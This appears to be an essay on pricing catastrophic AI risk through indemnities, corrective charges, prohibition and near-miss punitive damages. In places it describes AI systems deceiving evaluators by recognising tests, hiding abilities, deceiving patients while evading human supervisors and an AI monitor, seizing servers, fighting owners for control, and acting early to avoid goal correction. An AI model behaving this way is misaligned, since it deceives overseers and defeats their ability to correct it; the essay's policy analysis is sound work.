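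### Trout's government indemnity

Trout proposes a compulsory indemnity for AI that would avoid this mistake. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join the AI Disaster Insurance Program and pay a fee for each training run. In exchange, the government would cover the developer's liability for disasters too large to insure. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would answer a regular survey on how likely those disasters are.

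The government would deal with developers directly instead of backing up private insurers, so that it could set the price developers pay. Developers alone would be liable, however careful they had been, because Trout thinks they can usually prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The programme would have an expiry date or another way to return more of the responsibility to private companies over time.

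Governments usually have a financial reason to collect contributions in advance, since they will probably help the victims of any major disaster. But Trout notes that this reason does not apply to existential risks, because governments are judgment-proof too.

The promise to pay is therefore worthless in an extinction, and any deterrence has to come from the fee. Trout acknowledges that the programme can also be seen as a Pigouvian (corrective) tax. It would deter extinction just as well if the government collected the fee and promised nothing. The promise would help victims of survivable disasters, but it might also make developers more careless about those disasters, unless the fee reflected how careful they were.

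Trout wants developers to be able to lower their fees by reducing the risk, but whether the programme would allow this depends on details the proposal leaves open. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The sample survey question is how likely a disaster is for an AI trained on a given amount of compute.

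A fee based only on the answer to that question would resemble the old nuclear fee. The developer in the example could save money by training a smaller model, but not by spending $50 million to make the same model safer. It would get the $500 million saving only if the survey covered each developer's own safety measures.

The timing of the fee could also be a problem, because developers can take some precautions after training, such as restricting who can use a model or keeping it away from systems that control other machines. If a developer had already paid a final fee for the training run, these measures would save it no money. The government could deal with this by charging again before deployment, or by refunding part of the fee when a developer demonstrated that its later precautions had reduced the risk.

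Trout prefers this programme to punitive damages for smaller accidents, arguing that it would lead to fewer lawsuits and show developers more clearly which risks to reduce. That seems right if the government can measure the risks well enough to set different fees for different developers. Otherwise, developers would pay large fees that mostly reflected the size of their models and gave them little guidance on which risks to reduce.

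### Soares's apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has suggested that AI developers should have to buy "apocalypse insurance". Ordinary extinction cover would cost almost nothing, so his policy would immediately pay everyone whose life the developer puts at risk, before any catastrophe happens.

Soares thinks of paying for risk in advance as a trade. An airline whose planes have a small chance of crashing into the houses they fly over could in principle pay each resident a little for that risk. If the flights were valuable enough, the airline would still profit and the residents would prefer the money to a slightly safer life. The payments would also give the airline a reason to use safer aircraft. Soares argues that a developer that risks people's lives without being able to pay for the damage is in effect stealing from them.

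In the example, the developer's $1 billion would give each of the world's 8.2 billion people about 12 cents. If the developer took the precaution, it would owe each of them 6 cents. Few people would accept so little for a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. At the official American value, compensation for that risk would be $14,200 per person, or about $116 trillion in total, which no developer could pay. Soares would probably not count this as a flaw, since the premiums are meant to make reckless development unaffordable.

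Developers could raise the money by borrowing against the profits they expected to make if their technology succeeded. They would still have an incentive to take the precaution, because skipping it would increase the loan from $500 million to $1 billion, and they would have to repay the loan in the very likely event that humanity survived.

By the same reasoning, the developer may not always need to pay before the risk begins. Suppose it trained its model today and owed the charge in a year's time, whether or not anything had gone wrong. It would avoid paying if everyone died, but there is at least a 99.9% chance that it would have to pay, so halving the risk would still save it close to $500 million. Deterrence weakens when the payment depends on the catastrophe. Collecting early is still safer, because the developer might go bankrupt in the meantime or, if humanity were permanently disempowered,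 become too powerful for anyone to collect from.

Soares leaves several problems unsolved, including how to measure the risk and whether to charge on behalf of future people who would never be born. He presents apocalypse insurance as the right answer in principle but doubts the world could organise it. In practice, he recommends that governments enforce a worldwide halt to AI development until people understand it better.

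### What the money can do

These proposals would send the money to different places, but that doesn't change the developer's incentive. Halving the risk saves the developer $500 million whether the government would have shared that money among everyone alive, spent it on research or destroyed it.

The exception is money that comes back to the company that paid it. Suppose five developers each pay $1 billion, and the government spends the whole $5 billion on research that benefits them equally. If one developer cuts its charge by $500 million, the research budget shrinks by the same amount, and the developer loses a fifth of that, or $100 million worth of research. Its saving falls to $400 million, still far more than the precaution costs. But if the government returned each company's payment in full, the saving would disappear, as it does with a refundable bond.

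If a government saved the $1 billion to compensate future victims, it could cover about 70 deaths at the official value of a life. That would help after a small disaster, but extinction would leave no one to compensate. Money can only help people before an extinction, either by making it less likely or by giving those at risk something to enjoy in the meantime. Split among everyone at risk, the $1 billion would come to twelve cents each, which would hardly improve anyone's life. It could instead fund 20 more safety measures at $50 million each, if there were 20 worth funding.

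Trout would use some of the revenue for safety research, which developers tend to underfund because competitors share the benefits. Trout suggests correcting this with quadratic financing, in which the government tops up private contributions and gives more to projects with many contributors. The usual formula calculates a project's total funding by adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the sum. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, of which the government would provide $12 million. If a single developer gave the full $4 million, the government would add nothing.

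The formula rewards research that several developers find useful, and it spares officials from choosing the projects. But a developer could cheat by posing as several, or a group could agree to fund one another's projects, and Trout accepts that the scheme would need rules against both. Developers would also mostly support research that lowered their fees. If the fees failed to reflect some cause of extinction, such as a model that hides its abilities from its testers, developers would have little reason to contribute to research on it, and the public money would go elsewhere too.

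Paying everyone at risk avoids that problem, but people who receive a regular income from AI developers may not want the companies to slow down, and a government that relies on the revenue may not either. A charge meant to discourage dangerous projects could then give voters and officials a reason to keep them going. Spending the money on prevention is less likely to have this effect, though researchers who depend on it would also stand to lose funding if the risk went away.

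## Setting the charge, and deciding when to forbid instead

To set a risk-priced charge, a government has to estimate the chance that a particular AI model will cause a catastrophe, which a court never has to do.

### Why a tax needs an estimate and liability does not

*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) compares the two methods using oil tankers. The danger from a tanker depends on the strength of its hull, the training of its crew and the fishing and tourism along its route. A court can ignore these factors until there is a spill, then measure the damage and bill the owner. Owners of weak ships expect larger bills, so they have a reason to repair the hull or carry less oil. A tax office would have to work out the danger of every ship beforehand. Shavell assumes this is impractical and that the tax depends only on how much oil a ship carries.

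The best uniform tax per barrel equals the average expected harm per barrel across all ships. It is too high for the safest ships, which then carry too little oil, and too low for the most dangerous, which carry too much. Like the old nuclear indemnity fee, it also doesn't reward precautions.

Liability has a different weakness, which is that some injurers escape suit. Let *q* again be the chance that victims can enforce a claim. Shavell finds that the best combination makes injurers pay in full whenever they lose a case, and adds a tax of

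*(1 − q) × expected harm*.

If a shipowner is expected to cause $10 million of harm a year and victims' claims succeed 60% of the time, liability costs the owner $6 million a year on average, and the tax should add the other $4 million. Shavell relies on liability as far as possible because it reflects how dangerous each ship is.

After extinction, *q* is zero, so the tax has to equal the whole expected harm. Shavell does not discuss extinction, but this follows from the formula. Shavell adds in a footnote that companies can often afford such a tax when they could not pay for the harm itself, because the tax depends on the harm multiplied by its probability.

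For the tax to reward precautions as well, the government has to estimate each model's danger separately, and it can never check those estimates against outcomes. If a tanker tax were far too low, regulators would probably find out from a few years of spills. But suppose developers complete 1,000 training runs without a catastrophe. Humanity would have had a 37% chance of surviving them all if each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, and would almost certainly have survived if each had a 1 in a million chance. The clean record is compatible with both risks, but the charge should be a thousand times larger for the first than for the second.

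### The charge for a one-in-a-million risk

A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8.2 billion people amounts to 8,200 expected deaths. At the official US value of $14.2 million per statistical life, the expected harm is about $116 billion, or $14.20 for each person alive. The charge rises in proportion to the risk.

| Chance of extinction from one model | Charge |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $116 million |
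| 1 in 10 million | $11.6 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $116 billion |
| 1 in 66,500 | $1.75 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $116 trillion |

Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. The charge for a model with a 1 in 66,500 chance of causing extinction would equal that entire value, and the charge for any higher risk would effectively be a ban.

In practice, the charge would stop most projects at a much lower risk. The roughly $210 billion that Anthropic had after its share sale would cover the charge for a risk of about 1 in 550,000. But a company that expects a model to earn a profit of $10 billion will give up the project once the risk exceeds about 1 in 12 million, because the charge would then be larger than the profit.

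### Disputes about the multiplication

The $14.2 million comes from choices made by Americans, who are richer than most people and can pay more to avoid danger. Average income worldwide is roughly a sixth of the American figure. If the value of a life fell in the same proportion, the charge for a one-in-a-million risk would be about $19 billion. This would be closer to what people would accept in payment, but it would also make endangering poor countries cheaper than endangering rich ones. American agencies already refuse to value rich and poor Americans differently, and valuing people differently by country would be hard to defend for a risk that the whole world shares.

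The figure may also be too low, because people who accept money for a small risk of dying expect everyone else to survive. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that people can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but nothing hedges against extinction. Humanity should then be less willing to accept a one-in-a-million risk of extinction than 8.2 billion people would be to each accept a separate one-in-a-million risk of death. Labour markets don't show how much less willing, because nobody earns higher wages for risking everyone's life at once.

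Counting future people could change the charge more than either of these corrections. Suppose births continued indefinitely at today's rate of about 130 million a year, and each future life counted for $14.2 million, discounted according to how far off it was. At a discount rate of 3% a year, future people would count as much as 4.3 billion people alive today, and the charge for a one-in-a-million risk would rise from $116 billion to about $178 billion. At 0.2%, the lowest rate Growiec and Prettner consider, they would count as much as 65 billion people, and the charge would be about $1 trillion. Without any discounting, the charge would depend on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted, and even for a tiny risk it could exceed any company's assets. Someone who thinks that people who are never born lose nothing would leave the charge at $116 billion.

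These disputes change the charge by a factor of six in one direction and nine or more in the other. People disagree much more widely about the probability.

### What forecasters think the risk is

Growiec and Prettner collect published estimates of *p(doom)*, the informal term for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The estimates range from about zero for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, to nearly 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, and attributed about three percentage points of that to AI. "Superforecasters", chosen for their good records on ordinary questions, gave 0.38%.

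Surveys of researchers also show wide disagreement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

These estimates cover all future AI, but a charge has to apply to one model at a time. Suppose, very roughly, that 1,000 training runs share the total risk equally.

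| Whose estimate | Total risk | Average risk per run | Charge per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | Below 1 in 10 million | Below $12 billion |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1 in 260,000 | $440 billion |
| Metaculus users | 3% | 1 in 33,000 | $3.5 trillion |
| AI company leaders (low end) | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | $12 trillion |

The comparison is loose because the people quoted do not all mean the same disaster or the same period. Even so, a government would tax AI development if it believed LeCun and end it if it believed the Metaculus users. The leaders in the last row include Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who according to Growiec and Prettner have mentioned figures of about 10% to 25%. If the charge were based on those figures, none of their companies could afford to train a model.

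Such large disagreements can grow out of moderate ones. Growiec and Prettner break the risk into four probabilities:

- *p₁*, that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people arrives;
- *p₂*, that it then takes over the most important decisions;
- *p₃*, that its goals conflict with human interests from the start;
- *p₄*, that its goals are good at first but go wrong later and nobody can correct them.

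The total is

*p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄*.

Someone who puts every step at 50% gets a total of 19%, while someone who puts every step at 10% gets 0.19% and would set a charge about a hundred times smaller.

Forecasts of extinction also lack the incentive for accuracy that makes other forecasts useful. Metaculus users gain or lose points depending on how events turn out, but they can safely predict survival because points won't matter if everyone is dead. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning that the site's extinction forecasts are probably too optimistic.

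### Paying experts for honest answers

The indemnity programme that Trout proposes would set its fees through a survey, and would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to reward honesty. The behavioural economist Drazen Prelec published the method in 2004 for questions whose true answers nobody can check, which suits extinction well. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Experts answer a question, such as whether a certain model has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster.
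2. They also predict what share of the other experts will give each answer.
3. The organiser compares the actual shares with the average predictions.
4. Experts earn more if their own answer turned out to be more common than the group predicted, and they also earn something for predicting accurately.

Suppose 30% of the experts answer yes, but on average they predicted that 15% would. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, so everyone who said yes scores log(30/15), or about 0.69. The other 70% said no, against a prediction of 85%, and they each score log(70/85), or about −0.19.

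Honest answers tend to score better because people treat their own evidence as a clue to what others have seen. An expert who has seen alarming test results will expect more yes answers than colleagues who haven't seen them do. That expert will think the group's average prediction for yes is probably too low, so yes seems most likely to earn a good score. The same reasoning leads an expert with reassuring results to say no. As Trout notes, this works only if respondents expect a large enough majority of the others to be honest too.

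A developer that has to pay the charge has a strong reason to understate its model's risk. Suppose the government averages 100 estimates of that risk, including the developer's, and all of them are ten in a million. If the developer reports zero instead, the average falls to 9.9 in a million and its charge falls by $11.6 billion. Trout suggests either raising the rewards for honesty until they outweigh this gain or ignoring a developer's own estimate when calculating its charge. Ignoring the estimate is much cheaper. The developer could then affect only its rivals' charges, though that gives it a reason to exaggerate their risks.

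Collusion is harder to prevent. If five developers agreed to report zero for one another, each would save about $47 billion. Trout would fine colluders heavily, reward whistleblowers and ensure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers. Trout would also forbid participants to poll the experts shortly before the official survey, because the method relies on people predicting the results from their own knowledge. But the fines would have to be enormous to outweigh savings of this size, and lists of well-known experts' estimates are already public. Independent experts may also be scarce, since many who know most about frontier models work for or own shares in the companies that make them.

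One unusual advantage of the method is that a developer can report how dangerous a model looks in its secret tests without disclosing tests that might help competitors or attackers. Trout says the few existing studies of the method fit the theory but that the method needs more testing. Even if it works perfectly, it only reveals what experts believe, and they may all be wrong.

### What tests of the models can show

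Regulators could instead base the charge on evidence about each model. METR, an independent evaluator, has tried assessing several companies in the same way. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, of the risks from AI agents working inside those companies.

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assesses whether its models might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. It concludes that severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour and is still unknown to the company is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

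These phrases may describe the evidence fairly, but they are too vague to use for setting a charge. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 1,000, and the first reader's charge would then be 50 times the second's.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable of much worse, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. A charge based on those methods could therefore stay low while the risk rose.

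The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, although it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had better access, drawing on extensive private data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about how to put it together. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders could not check the conclusions. If a government used such evidence to set a charge, outsiders would probably complain that they could not check that either.

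A large charge could make the evidence about risk less reliable. If halving a one-in-a-million risk saves a developer $58 billion, the developer can save the same amount by persuading evaluators that it has halved the risk. It could be tempted to train a model until it passed the safety tests, and end up with a model that had learned to recognise the tests. Anthropic's report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

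### How much risk would be worth accepting

Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who weighs the risk of extinction against faster economic growth, without using the value of a statistical life. In their main example, advanced AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3%. The planner would develop the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction was below 0.28%.

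This answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (main example) | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 1 in 87,000 |

When the coefficient is above one, there is a limit to how good wealth can make life, so even very fast growth cannot justify much risk of losing everything. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most studies of individuals find a coefficient above one, but they admit that nobody knows whether the same number describes how humanity should treat extinction. Since the result can move from 45% to almost nothing depending on the coefficient, it is a weak basis for a precise limit.

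Their estimates of what society should pay are less sensitive to the assumptions. With a coefficient of 1, the assumption most favourable to taking risks in these calculations, the planner would still give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance of a disaster 50 years later, the planner would give up about 25% of consumption in the main example and more than 10% under every combination of growth and discount rates they tried. Current spending on AI safety is far below all of these amounts.

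The charge can still block a project that the planner would accept. At a risk of 0.28%, which the planner would barely accept, the charge would be about $326 trillion, more than any company could pay. The planner counts the gains to everyone, while a developer has to pay out of its own profits. If the benefits to other people really were as large as 30% annual growth, a full charge would block some projects worth their risks. A government could correct this by paying developers for benefits they cannot capture, but it would then need to estimate those benefits as well.

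### Charging or forbidding

Shavell identified four factors that should determine the choice between liability and safety regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for the harm, whether they would be sued, and what each system costs to run. A company that causes extinction will neither pay nor be sued, so liability won't work. The choice between a charge and a prohibition then depends on the other two factors, knowledge of the risk and running costs.

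Developers usually know more than regulators about how their models work and what it would cost to make them safer. A charge lets them use that knowledge to find the cheapest way to reduce the risk, and keep the saving. Faivre and Cen (2026) similarly argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that AI taxes in general can change companies' behaviour without prescribing how they build their systems.

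A charge also gives developers a reason to reduce risk below the limit a prohibition sets. Suppose the law forbids any model with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction, and a developer's model has a 1 in 200,000 chance. The developer could halve that risk for $1 billion. The model is already legal, so the prohibition gives the developer no reason to spend the money. Under the full charge, halving the risk would save the developer about $291 billion.

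That saving is so much larger than the cost that even a badly mistaken charge could persuade the developer to take precautions. If the government underestimated every risk by a factor of 100, the developer would still save $2.9 billion by spending $1 billion. To encourage precautions, the assessed risk most needs to fall when the real risk does. The level of the charge matters more for deciding whether the project should go ahead, since a charge 100 times too low would allow many projects that the correct charge would stop.

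A prohibition is better suited than a charge to cases where the risk is clearly high. If experts disagree about whether a model has a 1 in 10,000 or a 1 in 100 chance of causing extinction, the charge could be anything from $11.6 trillion to more than $1 quadrillion. The developer cannot pay either sum, so the regulator doesn't need to settle the disagreement. It only has to be confident that the risk is above the level at which the model should be illegal.

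Wrongly forbidding a model is also easier to correct than setting a charge too low. A government can lift a ban later, although people may have gone without new medicines in the meantime, whereas a catastrophe may prevent it from ever raising a charge that was too low. This favours prohibition when an estimate is very uncertain and a large part of the plausible range is above the limit.

Running costs do not clearly favour either system. One advantage of liability, according to Shavell's companion article, *The Corrective Tax versus Liability*, is that the state has to act only after harm occurs. A charge and a prohibition both require someone to examine every frontier model beforehand. Since few companies build such models, the examinations should cost little compared with the sums in the table, but finding enough qualified examiners could be difficult. Faivre and Cen suggest using tax revenue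 to pay for them.

Both a charge and a prohibition would also push developers towards countries without such rules. Faivre and Cen call this leakage when a tax causes it, and a charge of $116 billion would give a company a strong reason to move. Either policy would probably be effective only if all the countries where a company could train a frontier model agreed to it.

### The penalties in current law

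American law has no charge like the one in the table. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53 also caps fines at $1 million per violation.

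A $1 million fine equals the charge for a 1 in 116 billion chance of extinction. It is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the New York law covers. More importantly, the fines punish companies for failing to publish or report what the law requires. A developer that published its framework, followed it and reported every incident could train a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction and owe nothing for the risk. The laws may still help indirectly, because regulators would need this kind of information to set a charge or decide what to forbid.

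The AI taxes that legislators have proposed or adopted mostly address other problems. Faivre and Cen describe a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use. Neither tax would fall if a developer made its models safer, so neither is a risk-priced charge.

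### Amodei's proposal to block dangerous training

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law that goes well beyond fines. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. It would also limit how quickly companies could use new models to build better ones, and give government a role in pacing the most advanced development.

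*AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) describes a system in which government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for biological, cyber and national security risks and for loss of control. The government could then block a model's release or prevent a company from training it at all. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret. Parekh describes the result as close to a licence to train.

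The power to stop training matters for irremediable catastrophes because a model could escape or cause harm before its release. A law that applied only to commercial products would act too late in those cases.

In September, Amodei suggested either limiting the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or blocking models that became too capable without matching safeguards. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers blocking, because it gives developers a reason to make models safer. Like a charge, blocking would reward better safeguards, since a developer could improve them to get permission to train a more capable model. But the incentive would end once the safeguards were good enough for permission, and the developer would pay nothing for the remaining risk.

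Regulators would also have to decide when a model had reached a threshold, which is not always obvious. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a company and its evaluators can disagree about that after the fact, a regulator can expect similar disagreement when deciding whether to halt a training run.

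Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic voluntarily postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help make later models more capable. Amodei, its CEO, calls six weeks a very substantial delay when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. A legal requirement would impose the same delay on those competitors, so a cautious company would lose less by waiting.

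Amodei still rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and argues that the danger depends on how carefully people build AI. If he is right, a charge that rewards careful developers could be valuable alongside the power to block. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposal has been received coolly outside Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day that also called for limits on AI capabilities, but Parekh notes that it gave government no role in enforcing them.

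A government could both forbid models above a certain risk and charge developers for any risk below it. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, a developer whose model had a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing extinction would have to make it safer before training, however much it offered to pay. Once the risk was below the limit, every further reduction would lower the charge. Amodei also says that obeying the safety rules should not protect companies from liability, which would leave the courts to deal with accidents that society survives. That fits Shavell's formula, in which injurers pay in full for the harm that victims can sue over and the tax covers the rest.

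## Using smaller accidents to charge for the larger risk

Courts can award damages after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, though not after human extinction. If the award for such a near miss includes the expected harm of the catastrophe that did not happen, a developer can pay for the risk of extinction without paying anything in advance.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing extinction, for which the full charge would be $11.6 billion. It also has a 10% chance of causing a near miss first, after which a court would make the developer pay $116 billion. Before launch, the developer expects to pay 10% of $116 billion, or $11.6 billion, the same as under the charge. If a precaution halved the chance of extinction, the court would halve the award, and the developer would expect to save $5.8 billion.

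A developer with $200 billion could pay that award, so the rule gives it a reason to buy the precaution. A charge can therefore deter an irremediable catastrophe without being paid fully in advance. But the example assumes that a near miss is fairly likely, that the developer is very rich and that a court can estimate the risk, and each of these may be false.

### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson proposed such a rule in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which a self-improving AI system makes a huge discovery, quickly becomes far more capable and, after its values change, kills everyone. Hanson worries about this less than some people, but wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk is high and impose little burden if it is low. Foom requires many things to go wrong together, so Hanson expects many more cases in which only some of them do, such as a system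 that tries to hide its plans and fails.

Developers would be strictly liable for certain harms caused by AI and would owe damages of

*D = (M + H) × F^N*.

*H* is the harm to the victims. *M* is a fixed sum and *F* a multiplier greater than one, both chosen by lawmakers. *N* is the number of these eight conditions that contributed to the harm:

- the AI system was improving itself;
- it was acting as an agent;
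- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values had changed greatly;
- it fought its owner for control of itself;
- it stole property from someone other than its owner.

Suppose a system causes $5 million of harm and six of the conditions contributed. If *M* is $10 million and *F* is 2, the harm and *M* add up to $15 million, which doubles six times, so the developer owes $960 million. With one fewer condition, the developer would owe $480 million, so it has a reason to monitor the system properly and not to let the system improve itself.

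The fixed sum *M* matters when a system does something alarming but hurts hardly anyone. If an escape attempt met all eight conditions and caused $1,000 of damage, the developer would owe about $2.56 billion with *M*, but only $256,000 without it.

A court using this formula would not have to estimate the chance of extinction, but lawmakers would still have to choose *M* and *F*, and their choice greatly affects the damages. In the first example, raising *F* from 2 to 3 increases the damages from $960 million to $10.9 billion.

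In the AXRP interview, Gabriel Weil says Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts it would limit them much, because many of the conditions, such as self-improvement, are matters of degree. He also sees no good reason to give all eight conditions the same weight. Under the formula, a precaution that makes extinction less likely saves the developer no money unless it also removes a condition or prevents the accident. Still, Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose estimate of the risk is close to 100%, commented that the rule could help if the whole world enforced it.

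### Weil's formula

Weil would tie the award to the size of the risk. In Weil's main example, a company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into enrolling. It hides this from its human supervisors and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the patients ill, and they sue.

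Suppose 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm of that catastrophe is $2 billion, which Weil would divide among the patients, giving each $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. The company would owe much less under Hanson's formula if four conditions contributed (agency, a wide range of tasks, deception and poor monitoring). With the same *M* and *F* as before, the total would be $320 million.

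Weil's $2 billion is the right amount only if the accident was bound to happen. If it had a 10% chance of happening, the company would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Weil's general formula can correct for this. The punitive damages for one plaintiff are

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*.

The terms are:

- *N*, the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, in dollars (in Hanson's formula, *N* is a number of conditions);
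- *CP*, the plaintiff's own compensatory damages;
- *CT*, all the compensable harm that the defendant's conduct could be expected to cause;
- *EP*, the elasticity of the larger risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, meaning how much that risk falls when the company takes precautions against the injury;
- *EA*, the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the larger risk, *EP* is 1. If they reduce the larger risk by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2.

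If the clinical-trial accident has a 10% chance of happening, *CT* is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. Each patient's $100,000 harm is a tenth of that, so each receives a tenth of $2 billion, assuming equal elasticities. The 100 patients receive $20 billion in total, and the company's expected payment, at 10% of that, is the full $2 billion. Weil has also suggested basing *CT* on the harm the system actually did. That harm is easier to measure, but the company's expected payment would be too low whenever the accident was not certain to happen.

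Suppose *N* is $100 billion, a little less than the charge for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. The expected compensable harm, *CT*, is $200 million, the relative elasticity, *EP/EA*, is 1.5, and a plaintiff has lost $2 million. The plaintiff's loss is 1% of *CT*, and 1% of *N* is $1 billion. Multiplying by 1.5 gives punitive damages of $1.5 billion.

The elasticities shift punitive damages towards the accidents most indicative of the larger risk, without changing the total. Suppose half of the $200 million of harm comes from deception, with an elasticity of 0.6, and half from ordinary mistakes, with an elasticity of 0.2, so the average is 0.4. A plaintiff who loses $2 million then receives $1.5 billion in punitive damages if the cause was deception and $500 million if it was a mistake. Fifty plaintiffs of each kind would receive a total of $100 billion, which is *N*.

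Such damages would be an extraordinary windfall for the plaintiffs. Hanson later suggested paying part of them to "a much more diffuse recipient" than the people harmed, which would not weaken deterrence.

### Judging the risk as it looked before the accident

An accident changes what people know about a system. Suppose 1 in 100 systems of a certain kind is badly misaligned, and each misaligned one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. Before launch, the risk from each system is 1 in a million. After a system deceives patients, everyone knows it is misaligned, and the estimate rises to 1 in 10,000. After the company withdraws it, the risk falls to zero. A court could justify a charge a hundred times larger than one based on the pre-launch risk, or no charge at all, depending on when it measured the risk.

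Weil would use the risk estimate a reasonable person would have made when the company trained or launched the system, given the information the company had or should have had. That is the risk the company chose to take. Using a higher estimate made after the accident would also count the evidence from the accident twice, because the formula already increases the award when the accident was unlikely.

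The accident can still help a jury decide what the developer should have known, which matters because a rule based only on what developers did know would reward ignorance. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that when a company investigates its risks, it creates evidence for plaintiffs' lawyers, and that evidence of what it knew can expose it to punitive damages. Under Weil's rule, a test that revealed a larger risk would raise *N*. Companies would profit less from not looking if they were held to what they should have found, but a jury may struggle to say what an experiment that nobody ran would have shown.

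Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a company fails to investigate or disclose the harms it causes, or fails to hire competent independent investigators. He doubts that this would fully remove the incentive not to look for harms.

### Catastrophes that come without a warning

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that the method does not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by a near miss. For the method to work, developers have to expect that a near miss might happen, even if none does. In the best case, they would work so hard to avoid punitive damages that no court ever awarded any.

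The table shows how the rule's effect changes with the chance of a near miss, using the earlier example of a model that has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing extinction and whose developer has $200 billion.

| Chance of a near miss | Award needed to match the full charge | Developer's expected payment | Saving from halving the extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $23 billion | $11.6 billion | $5.8 billion |
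| 10% | $116 billion | $11.6 billion | $5.8 billion |
| 1% | $1.16 trillion | $2 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% | $11.6 trillion | $200 million | $0 |
| None | No award possible | $0 | $0 |

The rule charges this developer in full as long as the near miss has at least a 6% chance. Below that, the award is more than the developer can pay. At 1%, halving the extinction risk would reduce the award from $1.16 trillion to $580 billion, but the developer would lose its whole $200 billion either way. It could still save money by making the near miss less likely.

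Nobody knows how likely near misses are. Weil describes a system that scams people online to gain resources and takes over the server it runs on before someone shuts it down. Other systems might have narrow or short-term goals and not mind getting caught. Weil, drawing on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, also suggests that a system might act early, despite a real chance of failing, because it expects its developers to change its goals if it waits. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, worries about systems capable enough to do serious damage and get away with it. A system that could wait until it was sure to succeed would give nobody a reason to sue beforehand.

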